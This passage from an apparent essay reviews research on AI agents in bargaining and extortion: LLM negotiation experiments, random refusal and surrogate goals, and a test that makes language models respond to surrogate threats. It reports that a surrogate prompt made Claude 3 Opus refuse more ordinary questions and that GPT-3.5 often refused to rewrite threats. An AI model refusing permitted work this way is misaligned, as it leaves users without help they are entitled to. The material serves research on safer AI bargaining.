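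Most of the victims had made a mistake. Liang and Xu told the agents to reject any contract that would lose them money, but in 109 cases the buyer overestimated its revenue and in 29 the seller accepted less than its costs. The mistakes were concentrated in two older models that don't reason at length before answering. GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended in a harmful contract 36.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B's 20.0% of the time, while the three most capable models never signed one. A program that calculated the profit before each signature would catch such errors.

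A deliberate exploiter would look for such weaknesses. In a small side experiment, Liu and colleagues had a scripted buyer offer the full asking price but add an extreme clause to the contract, such as a right to refunds for a century. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B, acting as sellers, consistently refused. The result is mildly reassuring, but the clauses were blatant and the buyer could not learn from its failures.

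Delay could cause a much larger loss. Liang and Xu's agents took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. Each agent was told that a gain would lose between 10% and 60% of its value every round, depending on the experiment. With those discounts, only 66% of the possible surplus was left by the time the agents agreed. But a round between two programs takes seconds, and Liang and Xu call the discounted figures a stress test. The delay would matter if an employee had to approve each offer or the goods were spoiling.

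### When a stronger model meets a weaker one

In another 480 negotiations, Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 kept 64.8% of the surplus when it was the seller, while GPT-5-mini kept 47.7% in that role. Every negotiation ended in a deal, and the total surplus was about the same as when each model bargained with itself (96.8% and 96.1% of the possible surplus). As in Project Deal, the stronger model took a larger share without measurably reducing the total.

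Pairs of models from different companies lost slightly more of the surplus. All 1,440 of their negotiations also ended in agreement, but Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was a poor seller. When it sold to Gemini-3-Pro, the two realised 94.0% of the surplus, and Qwen kept about a fifth of that. Out of a possible surplus of 100, Qwen lost about 27 to Gemini, and the pair together lost 6. When it sold to GPT-5.2, Qwen lost about 15 to the buyer, and the pair together lost about 8. With Qwen as the buyer, either pair realised more than 98%. So Qwen's weakness as a seller mostly transferred value to the buyer, but it also led to contracts that were worse for the pair as a whole.

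An even split may not be the right standard for these pairs, but it is, if anything, a low one for Qwen, the seller. The experiment gave some agents more reason to hurry than others, and theory predicts that the more patient side gets more. The seller was the more patient side in two of the four settings and the buyer in only one.

Models with such advantages also exploited their counterparts less than theory predicts for perfectly strategic agents. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, its equilibrium share of the surplus was 13%, but buyers in the main experiment got 40%. When the buyer was much more patient, it got 71% instead of 91%. The models may be reluctant to press an advantage or may not recognise one.

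That could change if companies instruct their agents differently. The two sides' stated patience affected how they divided the surplus more than the models' capability did. Any company can tell its agent to act as if it had plenty of time, whatever its actual costs of delay. If every company does this, the advantage cancels out and the bargaining takes longer. Pairs in which both sides had the most patient instructions needed 3.39 rounds and failed to agree 2.0% of the time, more than in any other setting. There were so few failures in total that the difference in agreement rates could be due to chance.

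### Aggressive agents that met only their own kind

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* appears to show that aggressive bargaining earns more. Three players trade coloured chips over nine turns. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. The researchers ran 144 games with 216 people, then gave the same starting positions to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024, and to Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents are programs that estimate the other players' values from the trades those players accept and reject, then propose the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves. The table gives the results for games with three colours.

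| Players | Possible surplus realised | Proposer's average gain when others accepted | Average ratio of chips offered to chips requested when others accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

The Bayesian agents asked for the most and often had their offers rejected, but they still earned the most. Each type of player traded only with its own type, so the Bayesian agents' high earnings can't have come from exploiting people or language models. As a group, the Bayesian agents lost 20% of the possible surplus, while people lost 41%. We can't compute from these trades how much one type of player would have lost to another.

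The Bayesian agents were also ideal counterparts for an aggressive bargainer because they accept any trade that makes them even slightly better off, provided they have the chips. Against people, who sometimes refuse small gains they find unfair, the same demands would have led to more impasses. Rejection also did little harm, since it used up only one of nine turns and revealed something to the other players about the values of those who refused. By contrast, a buyer who refuses 135 for the machine may not get another chance.

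GPT-4o, by contrast, gave away more chips than it received. A group of GPT-4o agents lost nothing overall from this generosity, because each concession went to another copy of the same model. The group realised about as much surplus as people did. In the games with two colours, Gemini 1.5 Pro went further. Without pressure from an exploiter, it proposed trades that lost it an average of about $0.30 when others accepted them.

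GPT-4o did not play against the Bayesian agents, so the result of such a game is conjecture. Value that GPT-4o conceded within its own group would have gone to a different owner, and the total might well have risen, because the Bayesian agents were better at finding valuable trades. The researchers also suggest that people who learn they are dealing with a model that tends to concede may start to make harsher demands. Their game can't test that, because the players had no reputations and couldn't choose their counterparts.

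### A greedy player that gained less than its victims lost

The clearest case against treating exploitation as a transfer comes from a game called the Bargaining Table. Two players see discs of different values on a board. Without talking, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value; otherwise, both lose 20% of it.

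*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 93 university students who had played the game on ten boards in an earlier experiment. It calculates what the students' choices would have earned against other kinds of players. The table gives each side's total over the ten boards.

| First player | Second player | First player's total | Second player's total | Joint total |
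|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Student | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Greedy rule | Student | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Greedy rule | Greedy rule | −20.8 | −20.8 | −41.6 |
| Adaptive program | Student | 36.1 | 16.0 | 52.1 |
| Cooperative rule | Student | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | Student | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |

The greedy player is a fixed rule that claims every disc, not a language model. Compared with a student in the same seat, it earned 13.6 more, while the students on the other side earned 38.7 less. By these totals, about a third of the students' loss went to the greedy player and the other 25.1 was destroyed, or 1.8 units for each unit the player gained. This ratio happens to fall within the range of Anderson's estimates for crime.

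Even a third is too high. The greedy player gets a disc only if the student has already assigned it to the greedy player. If both claim the same disc, neither gets it and both incur a penalty. When both players are greedy, each loses 20.8, which is 20% of the value of all the discs, so the discs are worth 104 in total. The students' losses against the greedy player imply that they claimed discs worth 55.4 and left 48.6 to the other side. The greedy player therefore collected 48.6 and lost 11.1 in penalties.

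If the greedy rule had claimed only the discs that the students left to it, it would have earned the full 48.6, and the students would have earned 55.4 instead of losing 11.1. Demanding the rest gained it nothing and only destroyed value, which is closer to conflict than to a transfer. The rule did better than a student in the same seat because students sometimes each left a disc to the other and both lost as a result, a mistake the rule never made.

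The students couldn't respond to the greedy rule, because they had made their choices before they were matched with it. A student who knew they would face it would have done best to concede every disc. The student would then have ended with 0 instead of −11.1, the greedy rule would have earned 104, and the joint total would have been twice what the students achieved with each other. Exploitation would have been a transfer, and the ranking in the four-premise argument would have held. But others will copy a greedy rule that earns 104, and when two players who use it meet, they lose 41.6 between them, as hawks do.

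The adaptive program, which had learned from the choices of 38 other students, destroyed far less value than the greedy rule. It earned 12.3 more than a student in the same position, and its opponents earned 11.6 less, so the total hardly changed. It earned almost as much as the greedy rule, but its opponents earned about 27 more than the greedy rule's did. Exploiters that take similar amounts can therefore destroy very different amounts, depending on how well they predict what the other side will give up.

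The language models in this study were not very exploitative. With no special instructions, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and the larger GPT-oss-120B both earned 28.5, but the smaller model's student opponents earned 18.8, while the larger model's earned 32.0. The smaller model coordinated badly, which reduced its opponents' earnings by about 13 units compared with the larger model's opponents but did not increase its own. Someone who saw only how the two sides divided their earnings would have mistaken this loss for exploitation.

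When Aharon and colleagues told the models to maximise their own payoff, the models earned less. GPT-oss-20B's earnings fell from 28.5 to 25.3, and its opponents' from 18.8 to 15.0. The larger model earned about one unit less, and the students about half a unit less. Telling an agent to be selfish doesn't help if it can't tell which demands the other side will accept.

### Impasse without any conflict of interest

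Agents can also waste value when they want the same thing. Aharon and colleagues gave people and models lists of options and rewarded them only if they made the same choice as a partner they could not talk to. When the options were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, most people in Nottingham picked Saturday night. The models often split between two answers. More reasoning did not help, and GPT-oss-120B sometimes wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list.

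Mixed groups coordinated worst. When people in Nottingham tried to coordinate with each other, their choices matched about 2.2 times as often as random choices would have. That figure fell by 0.87 in a sample that combined people with GPT-oss-120B, partly because the instructions told the model that its partner was another language model. When the model was told that its partner was a person from Nottingham, the drop was 0.49. Models from the same family matched each other more often than a mixed set of models did, which fits the earlier finding that small reinforcement-learning agents coordinated better when they shared a convention.

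In a bargain, mismatches of this kind could cause an impasse that appears to result from greed, as clashing ideas of fairness do. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens when agents can talk, but the high agreement rates in the other studies suggest that conversation solves much of the problem.

### What the tests leave out

None of these experiments can measure the attempt ratio. In the supply chain and the chip game, the researchers decided who met whom. In AgenticPay's larger markets, agents could choose which seller or buyer to talk to, but each task started afresh, so giving in once did not attract anyone the next time. The students at the Bargaining Table could not avoid a greedy opponent or encourage another one by giving in. These designs favor agents that yield, because yielding closes the deal and a reputation for yielding does them no harm later.

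The tests also leave out extortion. In the bargaining experiments, an agent that walked away lost a deal, and nobody could threaten to leave it worse off than before. The closest thing to a fight was the 20% penalty for a disputed disc. The totals exclude anything principals would spend on defences.

An experiment to measure the attempt ratio would have to show exploiters how each agent had responded in the past. The exploiters would choose whom to approach and how often, with a penalty for each attempt, and the researchers would count the demands received by agents that pay and by agents that refuse. Both groups of agents would have to keep their policies long enough for the exploiters to learn them. The exploiters would also need to be able to harm an agent after it refuses, because otherwise the experiment would measure only how yielding agents attract hard bargainers.

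## Ways to deter exploitation while destroying little

An agent that always concedes invites exploitation, and one that never concedes destroys value whenever it meets a demand it considers unfair. An agent can instead concede only some of the time, or its designers can change what happens when a bargain fails so that failure destroys less value. Theorists have worked out both ideas in some detail, and researchers have tried the second on language models.

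### Refusing just often enough

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the sum is 100 and a fair share is 50. If the responder accepts with probability y, a proposer who tries to keep 80 gets 80y on average, which is less than 50 when y is below 62.5%. So a responder who accepts such offers 62% of the time leaves the proposer with an average of 49.6, slightly less than a fair offer would have brought.

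The machine sale works the same way if the seller names her price only once. At 120, she gains 80 and the buyer gains 20. An agent that accepts this price 62% of the time gets its buyer an average of 12.4 and wastes 38 of the surplus, while an agent that refuses everything above 90 gets its buyer nothing and wastes all 100. At 135 the seller gains 95, so the agent has to accept less than 52.6% of the time (50/95). A seller who knows this policy and cares only about her own gain will ask for 90. The agent then accepts and nothing goes to waste. (At 150 the agent should always refuse, because its buyer would be better off with no deal.)

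*Cooperative Oracles* formalises an idea of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Each player has a "fair set", the outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. A player can then accept less than it thinks fair, as long as the other side does not profit from asking for more.

Much less refusal is enough to deter exploitation when refusing leads to a disaster for both sides. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve they get 0, and if neither does they get −100 each. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each an average of 2, which is a natural fair outcome. Suppose one driver refuses the coin toss and commits to keep going. If the other yields 97% of the time, the aggressor gets 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85 on average, less than the fair 2. The other driver gets −3.97 on average, compared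 with −1 for always yielding and −100 for never yielding.

One formula covers these cases. Let F be what the exploiter would get by behaving fairly, G what she gets if the exploitation succeeds, and R what she gets if the agent refuses. Exploitation doesn't pay if the agent concedes with a probability below

(F − R)/(G − R).

For extortion, behaving fairly means leaving the victim alone, so F is 0. If the extorter demands T, spends k on making the threat and spends c on carrying it out, then G is T − k and R is −(k + c). The limit becomes

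(k + c)/(T + c).

For the online shop, T is 30, c is 5 and k is 2, so the limit is 7/35, or 20%. This is also the rate at which threats stopped being profitable when some companies paid and others refused.

| Case | Exploiter's payoff if fair | If the agent concedes | If the agent refuses | Agent must concede less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller asks 120 for the machine | 50 | 80 | 0 | 62.5% |
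| Chicken | 2 | 5 | −100 | 97.1% |
| Threat to the online shop | 0 | 28 | −7 | 20% |
| The same threat at a tenth of the cost | 0 | 29.8 | −0.7 | 2.3% |

An agent that refuses demands at random needs to refuse only occasionally to deter an extorter who would suffer badly in a conflict. When inflicting harm takes few resources, a refusal barely hurts the extorter, so the agent has to refuse nearly every time. If AI reduces the resources an attack takes, random refusal becomes much like the flat refusal it was supposed to improve on.

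The limit also determines how much the agent's principal loses when a threat or an unfair demand arrives anyway. At the limit, refusals cost the exploiter on average exactly the extra amount she would have gained by exploiting. The principal's average loss depends on whom refusal hurts more, which makes random refusal much cheaper as a defense against hard bargaining than against extortion. Refusing a price of 120 costs the seller 80 and the buyer only 20, so the buyer loses an average of 7.5 compared with always accepting. Refusing the extorter costs her 35 and the company 70, so the company loses an average of 56 compared with always paying.

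### Where random refusal breaks down

The seller may honestly believe that 110 is fair, perhaps because she is poor. A buyer's agent that considers 90 fair will refuse her price about 29% of the time. Suppose the seller's agent follows the same rule but thinks the buyer deserves a gain of 30. If the buyer offers 90, he would gain 50, so the seller's agent accepts less than 60% of the time. Neither side profits by exaggerating what it thinks is fair, but they still waste a large part of the surplus. Stastny and colleagues' argument about equilibria gives us reason to expect such losses when agents resist exploitation. The two sides could disagree much more over a real contract with 20 clauses than over a sale with one price.

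Even if both sides accept an even split, the agent may not know which price achieves it. If the seller's cost is 80, a price of 110 divides the surplus of 60 equally, but an agent that believes her cost is 40 will still refuse that price more than a quarter of the time. Believing whatever she says about her costs would be worse, because every seller would then report a high figure.

The calculation also assumes that a refusal is final. Suppose the seller can ask for 135 and, if the agent refuses, come back and ask for 90. If the first try has a 52% chance of success, she averages 0.52 × 95 + 0.48 × 50 = 73.4, well above the 50 she would make at the fair price. The agent can prevent this by rejecting every first offer that it considers unfair, or by refusing to reopen talks. But sellers sometimes return with a better price for innocent reasons, such as losing another buyer, and an agent that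 won't reopen talks will miss those sales.

Refusing to pay does not deter exploiters who do not learn. An extorter who sends the same threat to a million companies may never find out which of them refuse. Against her, a company that pays 20% of the time loses 86 per threat on average, while one that always pays loses 30. To keep refusing a counterpart that nothing can deter is as foolish as refusing to move out of the way of a falling rock. But someone may have built that counterpart because victims yield to such machines. In that case the builder does respond to incentives, and yielding will lead to more of these machines. An agent that sees only the threat may be unable to tell which situation it is in.

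Finally, the agent has to carry out the refusal. When the random draw comes out against paying, the online shop loses 100 instead of 30, and its managers will want to draw again. Governments that pledge never to negotiate face the same temptation. A company could tie the agent's decision to a random number that both sides can check, which would at least make a second draw visible. The extorter also has to believe beforehand that nobody will override the agent.

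Language models don't follow anything like this policy by default. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) found in preliminary trials that some models tended never to give in to threats. Others, including strong models of the time, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to harmful ones.

### Moving the threat to something harmless

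Random refusal deters threats by letting some of them do their full damage. A surrogate goal instead reduces the damage that threats do. It is an extra goal that a principal gives an agent so that others will threaten that goal rather than what the principal really cares about.

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the original example. Alice faces death threats from people who want her money, so she changes her goals to also care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he makes a sphere instead of killing her. The object is deliberately odd so that caring about it doesn't interfere with her everyday decisions. Baumann also suggests having Alice consider larger spheres worse, so that someone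 who wants to put more pressure on her will threaten a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

People can't easily change their goals like this, but a developer may be able to build such a goal into an AI agent. Suppose the online shop's agent pays half of the extorters who threaten an attack. Its designers then make it respond exactly the same way to an extorter who threatens to burn 5 of her own money, the amount an attack would cost her.

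| What happens | Company | Extorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays | −30 | 28 | −2 |
| The agent refuses and she attacks | −100 | −7 | −107 |
| The agent refuses and she burns 5 | 0 | −7 | −7 |
| Average before the change | −65 | 10.5 | −54.5 |
| Average after the change | −15 | 10.5 | −4.5 |

The extorter does exactly as well as before, and the company loses 50 less. The remaining loss is actually less than 4.5, because burning banknotes uses up hardly any real resources and makes everyone else's money worth slightly more.

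The extorter has no reason to prefer the surrogate threat if it pays the same as the real one. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests making the surrogate threat slightly cheaper for her. If the agent treated a threat to burn 4.5 like a threat of an attack that costs her 5, her average gain would rise from 10.5 to 10.75 and the company's average loss would stay at 15. Alternatively, the agent could give in slightly less often to threats of a real attack. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this changes how the agent handles an extorter who has never heard of surrogate goals.

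### Improvements that need no agreement on fairness

A surrogate goal can be a safe Pareto improvement, a concept that Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022) for principals who let others play a game for them. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds however the parties would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines the concept formally, using a transformation f that replaces each pair of strategies p with a new pair f(p). The transformation is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every p, each player does at least as well under f(p) as under p, and some player does better for at least one p.

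The advantage of a safe Pareto improvement over an ordinary compromise is easiest to see in Chicken. A coin toss gives each driver 2, but a driver who expects the other to swerve expects 5 and will turn it down. If both think this way, no single compromise looks good to both. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this dispute because neither driver has to give up the outcome they expect.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how this can work in a version of Chicken where the second player has a third option, to concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose it, because swerving always gives them more, but the total of 8 is higher than in any other outcome.

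The players agree to play a "token game" first. Each secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve", and a binding agreement then determines their moves in the real game. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays 3 in compensation, which leaves them with 5 and 3 respectively.

| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
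|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic problem as before, but no outcome is worse for either of them and most are better. If they would have dared 30% of the time in the original game, they should write "dare" 30% of the time in this one.

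If both players write "dare", each must still get −2 on average, so the agreement uses a lottery in which they really crash five times in 12 and both swerve the other seven. If the agreement ruled out crashes, writing "dare" would carry no risk, and both players would always do it. The token game reduces the damage as far as it can while keeping the same reasons for restraint.

All this depends on the players treating the two games as equivalent. Agents that care only about payoffs can reasonably be assumed to do so, but people and language models often respond to how a choice is described. The players also need a way to bind themselves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study agreements that let players destroy some of their own payoff, compensate each other or trade with outsiders who bet on the result. With outside bettors, improvements exist in nearly every game where the total payoff can vary.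 In randomly generated games, compensation between the players made improvements larger and much more common.

Safe improvements can also help someone who sets the rules for others. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers a person who must choose which of two games their friends will play. If one game is a safe improvement on the other, the person can choose it without predicting how the friends would play either. The operator of a marketplace for AI agents is in a similar position when it chooses a procedure for disputes.

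For conflicts between powerful AI systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes simulated conflict, in which agents bargain as usual and, if they fail to agree, accept the outcome of a simulated war, much as Powell suggested for countries. Another version is a renegotiation program, a set of binding instructions that changes only what happens if bargaining fails. In the Center's example, one agent demands half of the influence over a successor AI's values and another demands 80%, threatening to set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation programs, both make the same demands and still fail to agree, but they then fight for control without doomsday devices. This is an enormous improvement, even though a great deal of conflict remains.

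### A test on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe is the first experiment with surrogate goals. They compared four methods meant to make language models respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat.

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, taught a model to give the same answers to both kinds of threat.
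- A three-step procedure used separate conversations with the model. The first checked whether the message contained a threat to burn money, the second rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and the third responded to the rewritten version.
- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

An advantage of the three-step procedure is that the model making the decision never sees the threat to burn money, so if the first two steps work perfectly, it has to respond as it would to an ordinary threat. A model that knew about the surrogate goal might reason that burning money can't hurt its user, and refuse the demand.

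The researchers tested the methods on 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 wrote and people corrected. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spend money spreading damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same sum. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, could only give in or refuse. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

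Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step procedure came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. However, only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned, and it often refused to rewrite threats, so its results for the three-step procedure cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

A surrogate goal can also affect decisions when nobody is making a threat. To test for this, Oesterheld and colleagues had GPT-4 generate scenarios in which banknotes might burn for other reasons, such as an accident or a work of performance art, and kept 1,216 after filtering. The three-step procedure changed the models' decisions by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. The simple prompt changed them by slightly more than 5 points when the models reasoned before answering, and by more than 10 when they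 didn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points.

The simple prompt also changed responses to ordinary threats, and it made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on either. The three-step procedure did best overall, because it changes the model's response only when it detects a threat to burn money.

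The ranking may not hold for current models, because the experiment used models from 2023 and 2024 and newer ones may follow a complicated prompt much better. The more important limit is that no one in the experiment chose which threat to make. The experiment shows that developers can make a model respond similarly to two kinds of threat, which surrogate goals require. Nobody has tested whether an extorter would notice the change, believe it and switch to the harmless threat.

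### Why extorters might keep making the old threats

Extorters will threaten the surrogate goal only if they think the agent cares about it. But Baumann notes that once Alice cares about platinum spheres, she would prefer nobody to know. If Bob suspects a trick, he will threaten her life as before. The surrogate goal then achieves nothing, but it does no harm provided Alice still responds to death threats as she used to.

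The agent's responses to the two kinds of threat also have to match closely. Suppose the online shop's agent gives in to 50% of threatened attacks but only 47% of threats to burn money. The extorter will then prefer to threaten an attack unless the agent takes a threat to burn about 3 as seriously as an attack that costs her 5. If the agent gives in to only 30% of threats to burn money, she will prefer to threaten an attack even if the alternative costs her nothing to carry out. The company's managers could cause such a gap, because they will be tempted to step in when they see their agent about to pay 30 to stop a stranger from burning her own money. Even if the extorter can inspect the agent's code, it won't show her whether the managers will step in.

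A second difficulty is that the new threat may be easier to make. Attacking an online shop is a crime and takes some skill, while anybody can burn banknotes. In the example, the change reduces the company's average loss per threat from 65 to 15, so the change stops being worthwhile if the company gets more than about 4.3 times as many threats. An agent that took every threat to burn money seriously could easily attract more than that. It should therefore respond only to people who could credibly have carried out the original threat, but that is hard to check.

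Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a milder version of the problem, in which the extorter knows her own costs and the target doesn't. If the parties split the gains from avoiding the threat according to Nash's bargaining solution, the target pays

α(T − C)/2,

where T is the harm to the target, C is the extorter's cost of inflicting it and α, between 0 and 1, is how credible the threat is. Each unit by which a surrogate threat is cheaper therefore raises the payment by α/2. For a fully credible threat with a harm of 100, lowering C from 5 to 1 raises the payment from 47.5 to 49.5.

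The designer wants the surrogate threat to cost the extorter only slightly less than the original threat, but can't see the extorter's costs. In Baumann's example, the costs of the two threats vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the average costs are equal, the extorter chooses the surrogate threat half the time. If the surrogate threat costs 2 less on average, the extorter chooses it 92% of the time, but the target's average bargaining loss is about 3.6 times as large as when the average costs are equal. Accepting that larger loss makes sense if the original threat would be catastrophic, but may not if it would only be a nuisance.

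The parties also need a reason to take part. Once refusing no longer harms the company, it will want its agent to refuse more often. An extorter who foresees this will ignore the surrogate goal and threaten an attack. To prevent this, the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes that an agent's demands should be the same as if the other side had not joined the arrangement. Under a stricter version, they should be the same as if the agent had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't join. The group hasn't settled which condition is necessary. The stricter one would make timing important, because a company that decides how often to pay after it knows it is safe will choose differently from one that still has something to lose. It may be safest to give the agent its surrogate goal first, so that it dislikes burned money as much as an attack, and then let it decide how often to pay.

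Two parties may also prefer different improvements and bargain over them. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* describes conditions under which each agent would still choose to take part, and under which no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. Conflict would then be no worse for any agent than being exploited. But the result assumes that agents commit independently, can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different behaviour, and hold certain beliefs about agents that don't take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still examining how far it can relax these assumptions. It expects advanced AI systems to adopt such improvements by default, but worries that early systems or their developers may rule them out by accident, for example with a strict ban on any change to an AI's goals.

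### The extorter still gets paid

Surrogate goals and similar improvements reduce deadweight loss but leave the transfer unchanged. In the online-shop example, the extorter still collects an average of 15 per threat, and Baumann acknowledges that this money may make the extorter more powerful. If extorters compete for paying victims until they have used up their remaining profit of 10.5, the total loss rises from 4.5 to 15 per threat. That is still far below the 54.5 that the original arrangement destroyed, but the company is no better protected against further threats.

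Even if a surrogate goal makes everyone better off than paying half the time, another policy may be better still. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the justification for surrogate goals. If extorters can observe the company's policy and respond to it, paying less than 20% of the time prevents all threats, which is better for the company than any surrogate goal.

The two methods can work together, because each covers a weakness of the other. A company that pays 20% of the time loses an average of 86 whenever an extorter threatens an attack anyway, through ignorance or stubbornness. If the extorter accepts a surrogate goal, that average loss falls to 6, and she gains nothing on average. But the company has to be willing to refuse 80% of threats even without the surrogate goal. If it refuses that often only because the surrogate goal makes refusal harmless, the extorter has a reason to ignore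 the surrogate goal and threaten an attack.
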